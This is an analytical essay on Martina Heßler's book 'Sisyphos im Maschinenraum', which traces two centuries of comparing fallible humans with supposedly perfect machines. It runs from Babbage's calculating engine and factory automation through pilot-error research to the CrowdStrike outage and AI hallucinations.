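# Martina Heßler's "Sisyphos im Maschinenraum": a history of human and machine fallibility

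## The book, its author and its main claim

Martina Heßler's *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* ("Sisyphus in the Engine Room") is a history, written in German, of the idea that people are faulty and machines are not. Its subtitle describes it as a history of the fallibility of humans and technology. C.H. Beck published the 297-page book in Munich in February 2025. Heßler argues that for about two hundred years people in the industrial West have measured themselves against machines, judged themselves deficient and tried to fix the problem with more machines. She asks how this way of thinking arose and why it came to seem obvious, and she argues that the added machines kept producing new faults for people to repair.

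Heßler has been professor of the history of technology at TU Darmstadt since 2019. The organisers of the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis, the German non-fiction prize, nominated *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* in 2025, and their entry on the book lists her fields as the cultural history of technology, the history of objects and design, industrial cities, and relations between humans and machines. She also edited *Technikanthropologie* (2020), a handbook on the anthropology of technology, with Kevin Liggieri. Its contributors study how people have changed through and with technology. They assume that human beings have no single unchanging nature, and much of *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* depends on the same assumption.

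Heßler worked on the thesis for about ten years before it became a book. She sketched it in an essay for the magazine *Wespennest* (2015) and developed it in "Faulty constructions", an article in Alpsancar, Friedrich and colleagues' yearbook *Faktor Mensch* (2023). In the introduction, she says the book began with her astonishment at how many promises there were that machines would eliminate human failings, more than at the failings themselves.

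### What Heßler means by a "figure"

Heßler calls this idea the figure of the faulty human. The phrase refers both to people, who look faulty beside machines, and to the supposedly perfect machine they are compared with. She uses "figure" to mean a movement of thought that expresses a relation to reality, in this case people's relation to machines and to themselves, without describing what either is like. When someone says that drivers cause accidents and computers would not, Heßler examines the speaker's argument, the value judgement that comes with it and what the speaker hopes to achieve, rather than checking the accident statistics.

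Listeners at her lectures often objected that the comparison between flawed humans and superior machines is accurate. Pocket calculators do sums faster and more reliably than people, machine tools cut more precisely, and people get tired, tell lies and break rules. Heßler does not dispute any of this. She declines to compare the two again because any such comparison, whichever side comes out ahead, assumes that humans should be measured against machines and so reinforces the figure of the flawed human.

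Others dismiss the talk of perfect machines as advertising, too trivial for a historian to study. Heßler replies that people did not always take for granted what they do now, and that they repeat such phrases thoughtlessly because they have stopped noticing them. That seems right, but repeating a phrase does not show that anyone acted on it, and Heßler makes the larger claim that the figure was for decades an unquestioned premise of technical action. Only evidence from factories, roads and offices could support that claim, and her long second chapter is about such places.

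### How a trait becomes an error

Heßler's reasoning begins with the word "error". In the *Wespennest* essay she defines an error as a departure from a state that someone has declared optimal. Something is therefore an error only in comparison with a standard, and what counts as an error changes when the standard does.

She argues that from the early 19th century onwards, people were judged against machines. Mechanised production required precision, uniformity and regularity, and by those measures a human being is irregular, slow, inattentive and soon tired. In the article for Alpsancar and colleagues, she contrasts this with craft work. Nobody treated the unevenness of handmade goods as an error, and it could even count in their favour. Workers' hands were no less steady in the factory, but employers now had a reason to object to unevenness.

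If a person's fault consists in lacking the properties of a machine, a machine is bound to look like the remedy. Heßler calls this a "figure of immanence", because the machine is both the standard and the remedy. On her account, the history of comparing humans with machines explains why people kept seeing machines as the solution. This reverses the usual explanation, that we need machines because humans are limited and make mistakes.

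This kind of deficiency therefore appears only when someone describes people from the standpoint of machines, and is not an "anthropological constant", or fixed fact of human nature. People got tired before there were factories, and Heßler does not suggest otherwise, but she considers the practice of classing tiredness as a defect to be a product of history.

The argument fits some faults better than others. It fits fatigue and an uneven pace well, since they become defects only where work has to keep time with something that never tires. It fits wrong sums less well. Heßler's 2023 article places calculation alongside standardised production as a setting in which technical logic determines what is right and wrong, but arithmetic had determined that long before anyone built a calculating machine. The machine could add a comparison with something that seemed to make no mistakes, which makes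 a wrong sum look less like one clerk's carelessness and more like a flaw in the human species. A weaker form of the thesis therefore holds for calculation, in which the comparison changed the meaning of the mistake but did not create it.

### Sin, error and the deficient being

People complained about human imperfection long before there were factories, so Heßler has to show that the faulty human is something new. She takes up the question in the last part of the first chapter. The article in Alpsancar and colleagues' yearbook gives the fullest openly available version of her answer.

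Christian theology taught that people are born with original sin and measured them against a perfect God. Enlightenment writers worried more about unreason and error; Immanuel Kant compared humanity to wood too crooked to build anything straight from. A separate tradition measures people against animals, and German philosophers know it by the term *Mängelwesen*, or "deficient being". It goes back at least to Plato's telling of the Prometheus myth, in which humans are naked, barefoot and unarmed until Prometheus brings them fire and wisdom. Johann Gottfried Herder took it up in the 18th century, and the leading German philosophical anthropologist Arnold Gehlen did so in the 20th.

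These thinkers treat the lack as an advantage. Herder argues that humans must develop language and reason because they have no reliable instincts. In Gehlen's account, humans cannot fly and so build aircraft that outperform any winged animal. Humans start out as the worst-equipped animals, and for these thinkers that weakness explains why they come to rank above all the others.

Heßler finds a "family resemblance" between the deficient being and the faulty human, using Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for things that overlap in many ways without sharing one essence. Both ideas involve a comparison, emphasize the body's weakness, and offer the prospect that people can make up for what they lack and gain something more. She does not claim that one idea grew out of the other, and she is more interested in their differences. Herder asked how such a weak animal could survive at all, whereas a factory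 owner asked how well a worker performed. Herder's humans make up for their weakness with gifts that animals lack. The faulty human has to rely on the same machine that exposed the fault, and better output may then mean that the worker is no longer needed.

Philosophers thought up the deficient being while reflecting on the human condition, but Heßler says the faulty human came mostly from engineers, technicians and entrepreneurs, who defined human nature in passing while they tried to keep production running smoothly. The idea so became part of what the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg discussed as the lifeworld, the things people take for granted. Heßler also distinguishes the idea of the faulty human from the mechanistic philosophy of the early modern period, which divided a machine-like body from the mind, because the newer comparison ranks both bodily and mental performance.

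In the book, Heßler grants that the figure already occurs in the early modern period but says that it became established from the beginning of the 19th century. In the 2023 article, she says that the exact starting point is hard to determine and that she wants to trace how the idea became self-evident. Her case that the figure is new therefore depends on when it became widespread and habitual. An isolated earlier example would do little to weaken that case, but evidence that the comparison was already commonplace in, say, 1700 would weaken it considerably.

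### Why techno-chauvinism, and why two hundred years

Heßler opens the first chapter by sorting through the several names that critics of technology already had for excessive faith in machines. The American physicist Alvin Weinberg coined "technological fix" in the mid-1960s as a term of praise. He believed that one could solve social, political and economic problems by treating them as technical ones. For example, he proposed supplying residents of poor city districts with air conditioners and television sets to prevent unrest. He thought such measures would be quick and cheap, whereas social scientists spent their time looking for causes, and he even wondered whether the social sciences were superfluous. "Technological fix" soon became a term of reproach.

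The term "solutionism" was critical from the start. The writer Evgeny Morozov uses it for the urge to recast complex matters as clearly defined problems with computable solutions. He goes further than critics of the technological fix, because he also thinks that many of these problems are not problems at all and that inefficiency, ambiguity and opacity may be virtues.

Heßler prefers the term "techno-chauvinism" to "technological fix" and "solutionism". The computer scientist and journalist Meredith Broussard uses it for the belief that technology is always the better solution, and that the world improves as people use more computers. She adds that people who hold this belief regard algorithms as neutral and overlook the computer's own errors and limits. For Heßler the important part of the word is "chauvinism", because it describes a ranking in which people praise the machine, despise humans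 and belittle themselves. She wants to study this ranking, while the other two terms describe what happens when someone declares a social problem technical. She calls the faulty human an expression of techno-chauvinist thinking.

Heßler can use the term and still accept that machines do some things better than people. In an interview with Armin Scharf, *Design Shows That Machines Aren't Flawless*, she agrees that a calculator calculates better than a person, but she asks what "better" means. She says the word reflects values such as efficiency, productivity, precision and speed, and she thinks we should ask whether every situation calls for them. She thinks the use of robots in care homes, for example, needs far more discussion. In the book she turns this into a political question, in the broad sense, by asking what picture of a good society lies behind the wish to use machines to remove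 human error, and whether that picture is worth pursuing.

Heßler disagrees with Morozov and Broussard about when the phenomenon began. Both place it in recent decades and tie it to computers, data and the internet, and in part to the culture of Silicon Valley. Heßler agrees that Silicon Valley produces striking examples, among them a techno-optimist manifesto whose author announces that more technology can solve any problem. But she thinks that treating the attitude as Californian in origin drastically shortens its history and narrows its geography. She cites earlier historical research, according to which trust in technical answers to social and political problems had become common sense by the end of the 19th century. She dates the habit of ranking people below machines even earlier, to about two hundred years ago. The research on the late 19th century supports her only in part, because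 one can trust engineers to solve social problems without thinking poorly of human beings. Her earlier date rests on what she finds in the factories and calculating machines of the early 1800s.

### What Heßler takes from Günther Anders

The phrase "faulty construction" comes from Günther Anders (1902–1992), who thought that human beings look badly built when judged against their own products. Anders was a German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis, spent 14 years in exile in the United States and settled in Vienna in 1950. He used the English words in his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (Anders, 1956), published by C.H. Beck, which later published Heßler. An English translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, appeared only in 2025.

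Anders called the distance between people and what they make the Promethean gap, after the Titan who brought humans fire. Jason Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, describes the four forms Anders gave it. People can make more than they can imagine, do more than they can feel, and know more than their conscience can deal with. The fourth form, which Anders stressed most, is the gap between the manufactured device and the human body. His main example of the Promethean gap was the hydrogen bomb, whose makers could not picture what it would do. The gap between device and body matters most for Heßler's subject because it makes the body the part that does not fit.

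Fabio Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, describes Promethean shame, the feeling that goes with the gap, as the shame people feel at the embarrassingly high quality of things they have made themselves. Anders contrasted it with Promethean pride, the older satisfaction of the maker. In the *Wespennest* essay, Heßler retells his account of visiting a technical exhibition with an acquaintance, who fell oddly silent before the machines and could only murmur at what they could do. Anders interpreted the silence as shame. He also told a story from the Korean War in which an "electric brain" took over a decision from General MacArthur and reached a more humane one within seconds. In the 2023 article, Heßler notes that nobody ever proved the story true and reads it as a parody of faith in the computer's objectivity.

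Heßler calls Anders an indispensable inspiration and the most prominent source of cues for the figure of the faulty human. She also treats him, rightly, as part of the history she is writing. Anders attacked the contempt for human beings but accepted the comparison with machines that produced it. He took it as given that people had made things far superior to themselves, and concluded that people were obsolete. Heßler asks how this comparison came to be taken for granted. Dawsey objects from a socialist standpoint that Anders traces the gap between people and their products to the constitution of human beings as such and loses sight of particular social forces. Heßler's approach avoids this objection because she dates the idea of the faulty human and attributes it to people with particular jobs and interests.

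### The engine room, the chapters and the limits

The metaphor in the title also draws on Anders. In the mid-1950s he wrote that the system of devices is our "world", meaning that people no longer live among single machines they can choose whether to use. Heßler's engine room stands for this condition. All of life now depends on machines, from industrial plant to the digital systems used throughout the day, and everybody is busy keeping them in working order. She warns against picturing the engine room as a cellar where somebody out of sight keeps things going for everyone else. This constant upkeep is why the title refers to Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to push the same stone uphill for ever.

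Heßler outlines four chapters in the introduction. The first covers the rival concepts, Anders and older ideas of imperfection. The second traces the idea of the faulty human from the early 19th century through factories, calculation and decision-making, driving, companionship and lie detection. Heßler attributes the idea's force to the ideal of the regular, predictable mechanical machine. The third chapter covers the Sisyphus paradox and human factors research, the study of how to design machines that people can operate. The fourth covers the errors of machines since the 1970s, including computers, AI and implants.

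Heßler acknowledges that the book is mainly about Germany, with some attention to the English-speaking world. She looks for long-term continuities and marked breaks, concentrates on the period since 1950, and leaves differences such as those between the German Empire and National Socialism to specialist articles. A global comparison was beyond the project's scope, and she expects that even including other European countries would change the story. This limit matters somewhat because she also calls the figure a basic configuration of Western modernity, and sources mostly from one country cannot show how far that description holds for the rest of the West.

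## Machines as the cure for human error, and the defence of people

In her second chapter, Heßler starts looking for the faulty human in the factory, an obvious place because factory owners want fast, even production and mechanical machines supply it. She finds the same argument in four other fields, from calculation to lie detection. In each field, people complain of a human failing, praise a machine for not having it and promise a better world once the machine takes over.

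### The factory

Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist, toured the English mill towns and published an admiring book about them in 1835. He thought muscular effort was fitful by nature. He considered Richard Arkwright's great achievement in cotton spinning to be less the machinery than training people to give up their irregular habits and keep pace with a machine that never varied. Ure reported that wherever a task needed an especially steady hand, mill owners took it from the skilled worker as soon as they could and gave it to a mechanism that a child could supervise.

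Ure also promised a kinder world. In the woollen mills, preparing wool for spinning still depended on the manual skill of workers called slubbers, whose machines were fed by children. Ure described slubbers who came back late from the beer shop, ran the machine too fast for the children to keep up, and beat them with a wooden rod. He welcomed a new invention that he said would soon automate this process too.

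In her 2023 article for Alpsancar and colleagues, Heßler quotes Ure's warning that workers' irregularities "may do great damage to the whole", and reads it as a complaint that people are weak, slow and uneven. But the sentence she quotes is about good workers. Ure says that the more skilful a man is, the more self-willed and intractable he tends to become, and the less he suits a mechanical system. He also says that self-acting machines allow owners to replace men with women and children, who cost less. Ure therefore used "irregularity" to mean both an unsteady hand and an independent will. Heßler may well be right that an unsteady hand became a fault only when workers were compared with machines, but masters had complained about disobedient workers long before there were factories.

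Later engineers made much the same complaint about human unsteadiness. Heßler's article cites the production engineer Carl Dolezalek, who wrote in 1938 that removing people from mass production also removed their errors. In 1946 Eric Leaver and John Brown described a factory without workers for the magazine *Fortune*. Its machines would see, hear and feel better than people, produce cheap goods, and never sleep or strike. A 1974 article in the journal of the German engineers' association listed human failings, including laziness and mental sluggishness. In 2015 engineers were still promising a "smart factory" in which human error could no longer happen.

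### One case in full: Babbage's tables

The English mathematician Charles Babbage went through every step of the argument. Astronomers, insurers and navigators in his day relied on printed tables of numbers, which some people calculated by hand and others set in type. In 1822 Babbage wrote an open letter to Sir Humphry Davy, president of the Royal Society, about a machine that would do both jobs. He began with the errors in existing tables. A friend had corrected more than five hundred in one highly regarded set of French astronomical tables, and when the two of them leafed through the corrected copy, they found a new one on the fourth page they opened. Babbage blamed carelessness, mostly at the printer's. He thought such errors especially dangerous because two people who calculate separately from the same table will get the same wrong answer, and so seem to confirm each other.

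Babbage's machine worked by repeated addition. He demonstrated a small model with the formula x² + x + 41, which gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61 for x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gaps between these numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, increasing by 2 each time. Adding 2 to the last gap gives 10, and adding 10 to 61 gives the next number, 71. A machine that can only add can therefore continue the series for as long as its wheels are turned. In one trial the model produced 44 digits a minute, and Babbage doubted that many clerks could even copy at that speed for hours.

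Babbage then considered how much labour his machine would save on a project like Gaspard de Prony's. Prony had directed three groups of people in producing an enormous set of tables for the French government. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight skilled calculators turned them into starting numbers. Sixty to eighty others, few of whom knew more than basic arithmetic, did additions and subtractions in a set order. The machine would replace this last group entirely, and Babbage estimated that it would cut the staff from 96 to 12. Because Prony had already reduced this group's work to steps that required no judgement, they were unlikely to compare well with a machine.

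*The calculating engine* (1834), an article in the *Edinburgh Review*, went much further. Project Gutenberg's edition names Babbage as its author, but Heßler attributes it to the science writer Dionysius Lardner. The article promises tables "absolutely accurate in every individual copy" and contrasts the engine's wheels with "the arbitrary and capricious evolutions of the fingers of typographical compositors". Its author expected the finished machine to advance civilisation as well as science. In her article for Alpsancar and colleagues, Heßler writes that Lardner also reported 3,700 errors in a sample of forty tables, and she finds the way people counted and listed such mistakes almost obsessive.

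Babbage was more careful. He too hoped to exclude every error, but he designed a way to catch the machine's own. Somebody would calculate the last number on a page beforehand, and if the machine arrived at a different number, it would do the whole page again. He also had a test for whether the person filling the boxes of type had put in a wrong piece. *Automatic Computation*, a study of Babbage's methods, reports that four of his five early papers on his engines explore their mathematical promise. He made his strongest case from human error in the letter to Davy, which he wrote to win wider support. He evidently expected outsiders to find that argument convincing, which supports Heßler's claim that the idea was widely shared. The letter is weaker evidence that engineers built such machines because they thought people were faulty.

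### Machines that decide

Babbage's engine could only add, but the idea of a machine that reasons was older. The "chess Turk" of 1769 was a figure in Turkish dress that seemed to play chess by clockwork, while a person hidden in the cabinet chose the moves. Dorothea Schmidt (2025), who reviewed Heßler's book in the *Besprechungsteil* (review section) of the journal *Technikgeschichte*, cites the Turk's early popularity in support of Heßler's view that talk of faulty humans was never limited to machines at work. The Turk is weak evidence for this. Audiences evidently enjoyed the idea of a reasoning machine before the industrial age, but they could do so without thinking less of people, and the skill they saw was the hidden player's.

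After the Second World War, the idea that machines could cure human error took a more serious form with the computer. Heßler's article for Alpsancar and colleagues draws on the historian Paul Erickson and others, who describe the "cold war rationality" that American scientists such as Herbert Simon and Herman Kahn developed under the threat of nuclear war. These scientists regarded people as emotional, illogical and unpredictable, and wanted to keep them out of decisions. They believed computers would make the world safer because they would follow their rules.

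"Error" means something different in decision-making than in arithmetic, because nobody can look up the right answer to a nuclear crisis. Anyone who calls a human decision faulty because feeling entered into it, or because it was inconsistent with an earlier one, is defining a good decision as one made the way a computer would make it. Decision-making therefore fits Heßler's account much better than arithmetic does.

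### Drivers, companions and liars

Complaints about drivers multiplied in the second half of the 20th century, once large numbers of people owned cars. Many of the examples in Heßler's article for Alpsancar and colleagues come from the magazine of the ADAC, the German automobile club. Its writers describe drivers as rude, selfish and unwilling to obey rules. They also criticise drivers' physical failings, saying that they get tired, react slowly, misjudge speed and don't notice that their eyesight is weak. In 1962 a doctor regretted that human fallibility limited such a brilliant invention as the car.

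The ADAC's vice-president said in 1957 that automated driving would be precise and free of error, and supporters of self-driving cars still promise fewer accidents. Heßler notes that since the 1960s many people have rejected the simple view that drivers are the main cause of accidents, though others have kept repeating it.

In friendship and love, people's alleged fault is unreliability. Heßler quotes a claim that AI friends are always there for you, are never in a bad mood and can read your every wish. According to Schmidt, the chapter also deals with robots in care homes and as sex objects. In the introduction Heßler asks what a sex robot has to do with industrial production, and part of the answer must be that people are promised a companion as dependable as a spinning machine. That standard suits mill workers, whose purpose the owner could state exactly, better than it suits companions.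 A friend who met every wish would have no wishes of their own, and most people want a friend who has some.

Heßler counts the lie detector among what she calls moral machines. Schmidt reports that the book discusses lie detectors as "truth machines". Unlike people, they supposedly do not lie, and they are meant to make society more honest and more just. They monitor people instead of replacing them the way factory machines and self-driving cars do.

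Babbage had already recommended machinery for that purpose. In a later book on manufacturing, he praised it as a check on inattentive, idle or dishonest people, and described a clock that recorded whether a night watchman had pulled a cord every hour on his round. The clock measured exactly what the owner wanted to know. A lie detector, by contrast, records pulse, breathing and the like, and an examiner must decide whether they indicate a lie, so the machine still depends on fallible human judgement.

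### People as the last "bug"

Heßler opens the book with recent versions of the argument. Chris Urmson, former head of development for Google's self-driving cars, called people the last "bug" in the system. A Japanese hotel owner was delighted that his reception robot had better manners than human receptionists. In New York, the operator of a coffee bar praised his robot because it needed no breaks, never went to the toilet and could work 24 hours a day. The manufacturer added that robots do not steal, need no tips and make better coffee because they calculate the brew perfectly.

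The coffee-bar list fits Heßler's thesis unusually well because most of the items on it are not errors. A barista who takes a break does nothing wrong and does not spoil the coffee, but the break costs the owner money.

In medicine, by contrast, the standard for error comes from the patient's illness, since a doctor who misses a tumour has made a mistake whether or not a machine would have found it. Heßler cites a computer scientist who argued that AI could improve health care because people tire while making diagnoses and lost their overview of the data long ago, whereas AI is "neutral" and keeps a cool head. But even a very accurate system might not be neutral, because it could reflect somebody's choice about, for example, how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer tumours.

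The roboticist Ronald Arkin applied the argument to killing. He expected drones to kill more humanely than people, because people in war act out of fear, anger or revenge, while drones have no emotions and follow clear rules. Soldiers do commit atrocities in anger, but Arkin's conclusion also requires that the rules are humane and that the drone can tell when they apply, for instance whether a person is a fighter or a civilian. The argument also leaves out soldiers whose feelings stop them from firing.

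If machines really are better in every respect, Heßler continues, then a world of machines alone would be better. Some writers have said as much. The scientist James Lovelock predicted a new age, the Novacene, in which hyperintelligent machines would understand the Earth better than people do and therefore treat it better. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a world without human beings and, in Heßler's reading, saw little to regret in it. The hotel owner and the ADAC, by contrast, had promised a better world for people. When he thought of mass murder, poverty and the ruined climate, the novelist Daniel Kehlmann found the idea of more reasonable successors almost reassuring, but he did not want to live in their world.

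### What machines lack

Others have rejected this ranking for as long as calculating machines have existed. Heßler notes that early 19th-century critics doubted that proper calculation was possible without human care and a "wise" assessment of the results. In the 1970s and 1980s, the American philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle became the best-known defenders of people against computers. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that people rely on intuition and practical skill, which nobody can fully write down as rules. Searle argued that a program manipulates symbols without understanding what they mean. Critics of today's AI more often say that it lacks creativity or genuine emotion.

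Lewis Mumford, an American historian and critic, objected to the whole mechanised way of life, which he called the "megamachine", more than to the computer itself. Heßler places him in the conservative cultural criticism of the 20th century, together with the Swiss historian Sigfried Giedion and the German writer Friedrich Georg Jünger. Giedion described how mechanisation extended to living things, in slaughterhouses that turned animals into saleable meat and in bakeries whose bread was as springy as a rubber sponge. Jünger portrayed the perfection of technology as frightening. All three writers feared this perfection, so they must have believed in it about as firmly as the engineers did.

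Defending people by pointing to what machines cannot do works only until a machine does it. When the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people lamented that humanity had lost its honour. Heßler connects their reaction with a mocking remark that computing pioneer Alan Turing had made decades earlier, that people, intellectuals included, were unwilling to admit they might have rivals in intelligence. Nobody had felt dishonoured when cranes proved stronger than people, but the chess defeat hurt because those who lamented it had already tied human worth to how well people think. Anyone who does that has accepted the contest between humans and machines, even while hoping that humans will win.

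### Criticism from within

Heßler does not join the defenders, because they keep the rigid opposition between human and machine and merely reverse the ranking. Many of them also put humanity at the centre and worry mainly about losing its supposedly unique position. In her article for Alpsancar and colleagues, she adds that they never address the claim that people are faulty compared with machines, but reply that people have other merits. Even the philosopher Hans Blumenberg, whose idea of the lifeworld she borrows, wrote that calculating machines had reached a perfection that the human brain could practically no longer match.

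This objection fits Dreyfus, Searle and Mumford better than it fits Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Heßler also lists among the critics. She credits him with an ethical argument as well. In the 1970s he urged people to look closely at what they were delegating to machines. Even if a machine would do the job flawlessly, one can still ask whether it should care for the old or sentence the guilty. The question does not depend on machines being limited or humans having a special rank, and Heßler's own doubts about robots in care homes come close to it. She calls such questions highly important, but sets them aside to ask how the figure of the faulty human became so powerful.

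Heßler starts her own criticism by taking the engineers' promises of perfect machines at face value. She then traces what came of them and looks for the dilemmas they led to. In this way she criticises the figure "from its interior", as she puts it, and not in the name of a humanity that machines threaten. Applied to Babbage's engine, this method would begin with the people who still had to fill the boxes of type and check the last number on the page.

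An engineer who cares only about reliability cannot dismiss such criticism as nostalgia, because the critics also judge machines by reliability. But the criticism works only where machines have fallen short of what their makers promised. A critic would still need Weizenbaum's question for a machine that worked as promised. Heßler's case therefore depends heavily on what happened after people installed the machines.

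## Why removing human error kept making new work for people

After people installed the machines, they had more to look after than before. In the introduction, Heßler summarises her third chapter as the story of a Prometheus who turned into Sisyphus. People built magnificent machines, ran into their own limits, and built more. She compares this to a drug, because people came to depend on machines that kept causing them new problems. A drug user needs the next dose partly because of the last one, so the comparison suggests that machines not only have side effects but also create part of the need for more machines.

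### Drivers too slow for their cars

In her 2023 article for Alpsancar and colleagues, Heßler uses the example of Ernst Hornicke, who wrote in the ADAC's magazine in the early 1960s, when large numbers of Germans were buying cars. Hornicke said that a car multiplied its owner's powers and turned Müller into "Müller 220". He described drivers as centaurs with sheet-metal skin, who took the car's strength for their own and felt the loss of a driving licence almost like the loss of a limb.

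Cars gave drivers more power than they could handle. Drivers misjudged their speed, reacted too slowly and could not see every obstacle from their seats. These weaknesses had mattered little at walking pace. Governments and manufacturers first tried rules, penalties and safer car design. From the 1970s and 1980s, engineers added assistance systems to watch for human weaknesses such as falling asleep at the wheel, detect obstacles or increase braking power. Self-driving cars are supposed to eliminate driver error by removing the driver. The yearbook's editors imagine a further step, in which the car advises a tired driver to take a break and an AI system raises the insurance premium if the driver carries on.

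In each round, a machine extends one human ability until another, which used to be good enough, falls short. People then class this second limit as an error and look to another machine to fix it. Meanwhile the machines become more complex and break down in more ways, and people have to repair them. Heßler quotes the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who thought that technology makes up for each lack by producing a new one, "always more complex and always less manageable" than the last.

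This sequence comes from the article, but the book also covers driving. *On the fallibility of humans and technology* (2025), the University of Stuttgart's announcement of a book presentation, mentions seat belts.

The history of driving supports Heßler's main point that each remedy left or created another problem, but it fits the image of Sisyphus less well. His stone rolls all the way back down, whereas far fewer people die on German roads today than in 1970, even though there are many more cars. Seat belts helped, and they need almost no maintenance. Heßler also describes how people began with rules and penalties, so they did not always turn to machines as soon as drivers made mistakes.

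### Pilots and their levers

Human factors research began in the United States during the Second World War. Heßler stresses in the introduction that the researchers still regarded people, with their errors and limits, as a problem. But they examined the machines just as closely. If a machine overtaxed its users, engineers had to scale it down until people could operate it. Heßler's German verb for this, *abrüsten*, also means "to disarm".

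Paul Fitts helped set up a psychology branch at the Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio in 1945. He and his colleague Richard Jones then produced one of the founding studies of the field, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display, I* (1947). They wanted to know how to design instruments that would make pilots more efficient and accidents rarer. Through recorded interviews and written reports, they collected pilots' detailed accounts of 270 errors in reading and interpreting instruments. They put "pilot-error" in quotation marks in the study's subtitle.

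They also studied 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). They concluded that so-called pilot error came from a mismatch between how pilots worked and how other people assumed they worked. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis had already designed controls that pilots could tell apart by touch. If two levers feel the same, a pilot who is looking out of the window may pull the wrong one. An engineer can prevent that mistake by changing the shape of one lever, without replacing the pilot. Whether the pilot or the levers seem faulty depends on whether we compare the pilot with a machine that never confuses two levers or judge the levers by how well they suit a human hand.

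The method suited designers who needed to know which confusions to prevent. It could not show how often pilots made mistakes, because Fitts and Jones collected only errors, not the many occasions when pilots read an instrument correctly. They also could not interview anyone who had died as a result of a mistake.

Four decades later, the conference paper *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted their questions to driving and computer use. People made very similar errors with the controls of cars and computers, but the categories for misreading instruments transferred less well. The similarity can support either side, because it may mean that designers of different machines create the same sources of error or that people bring the same habits to every machine.

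In the heading of her section on this research in the 1950s, Heßler describes the researchers as lawyers for human plaintiffs, but their support for people was rather half-hearted. In a report for the US Air Force, Fitts looked for the sources of human error in man-machine systems, but he treated people as "links" in those systems, and an engineer may replace a weak link. Heßler says that researchers did begin to consider the errors of people and machines in relation to each other. After that, it made less sense to ask which of the two was faulty in itself.

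### A new age of technological error

In the interview with Scharf, Heßler says that a new era of technological error began in the 1970s and 1980s. One of the two causes she gives is the spread of software, which always has faults. A gear works until it wears out or breaks, but a programmer's mistake is in the program from the first day and may have no effect until an unusual combination of inputs triggers it. Large programs have too many possible combinations for anyone to test them all.

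The other cause is the growth of large, complex technical systems. Heßler cites the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such systems are inherently prone to failure. Several small faults, each harmless alone, can combine in unforeseen ways. If the parts also depend closely on one another, the trouble spreads before the operators understand it. Perrow thought extra warnings and safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity, an idea very close to Heßler's spiral.

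In her article for Alpsancar and colleagues, Heßler reports that writers in the journal of the German engineers' association often complained about human errors until the late 1970s and early 1980s. After that they did so much less, and wrote about technical faults, maintenance and repair. This is good evidence because these were the people who had praised the perfect machine. Heßler's date marks the arrival of a new kind of fault and a change in what engineers worried about. The evidence does not show that earlier machines were reliable, since boilers exploded and trains crashed long before anyone wrote software.

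Software faults can also stay hidden for years. Scharf asked Heßler about 1,440 "ghost teachers" in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, where an administrative system had wrongly recorded vacant teaching posts as filled. Heßler found it remarkable that nobody had noticed for so long, and said it was still unclear whether a simple coding mistake or a combination of problems had caused it. People had already observed in the 1970s that sometimes even the developers do not know what went wrong.

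Heßler writes in the introduction that as the image of the infallible machine faded, the supposedly faulty humans became heroes, or else what Anders called *Objekthirten*, "object shepherds", who had to correct the machines' errors. In the interview she mentions the robot vacuum cleaner that gets tangled in cables and stays stuck until somebody frees it. People tend to feel sorry for a stuck machine and stop thinking of it as superior, but others get angry. She recalls an American who shot his computer in the backyard, and says many people sympathised with him.

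### CrowdStrike and the sprinkler

The shepherds had to work on a very large scale during the outage of July 2024. Jürgen Schmidt reports in *The crowdstrike fiasco* that CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects computers from attack, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Restarting them did not help, because Windows got stuck at the same point each time.

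heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* explains why the damage was so great. CrowdStrike had hardly tested the update and sent it to all systems at once, although companies usually release updates in stages. It stopped the distribution after an hour and 19 minutes, but that did nothing for the computers already caught in the loop. Much of the security software also ran in the core of the operating system, so a fault there brought down the whole computer and not just one program.

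People had installed this software to prevent harm. Eikenberg, in *Comment on CrowdStrike*, compares it to the sprinkler system at the Berliner Ensemble theatre, which went off during a performance although there was no fire, and flooded the building with 15,000 litres of water. He still considers security software essential. Goldman (2024), in *A risky trade-off made CrowdStrike’s outage so devastating*, reported that cybersecurity leaders saw no easy fix.

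CrowdStrike promised that such an outage would never happen again. Heßler told Scharf that nobody can keep such a promise, and that the company should have explained how manufacturers and users could prepare for the next failure. She is right about outages in general, but CrowdStrike could have caught this fault with ordinary testing, or limited the damage by updating a few computers first. The outage was therefore less inevitable than the accidents Perrow had in mind. People who treat every failure as the natural result of complexity may excuse a company that skipped a routine precaution.

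### Machines inside the body

The fourth chapter ends with a section on "everyday cyborgs", people who live with implanted technology. Heßler says in the introduction that implants can be defective and need maintenance and repair, and that broken technology inside the body can be horrifying. She describes these people's experiences as a dismaying illustration of the faulty technological condition in which people now live.

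The spiral can also occur within a single person, as it does with implants. A pacemaker makes up for a weak heart, but its battery runs down, and a surgeon eventually has to replace it. The patient has exchanged one weakness for another, which is usually well worth it. But they now depend on a manufacturer as well as on their heart, and they cannot put the device aside when it goes wrong, as they could a laptop.

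### AI errors without a broken part

Heßler argues that AI is a new kind of machine because it no longer matches the mechanical ideal of regularity. She gives three reasons in the introduction: nobody can predict its behaviour, people cannot always detect its errors, and it has become unclear what a technological error is.

A spinning machine fails when it stops working as designed, and a mechanic can look for the worn part. Developers train a chatbot on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and it generates a false sentence by the same process as a true one. When it makes up a book, an error people call a hallucination, no part has broken. Heßler told Scharf that such errors are inherent to the system and come from its statistical way of working.

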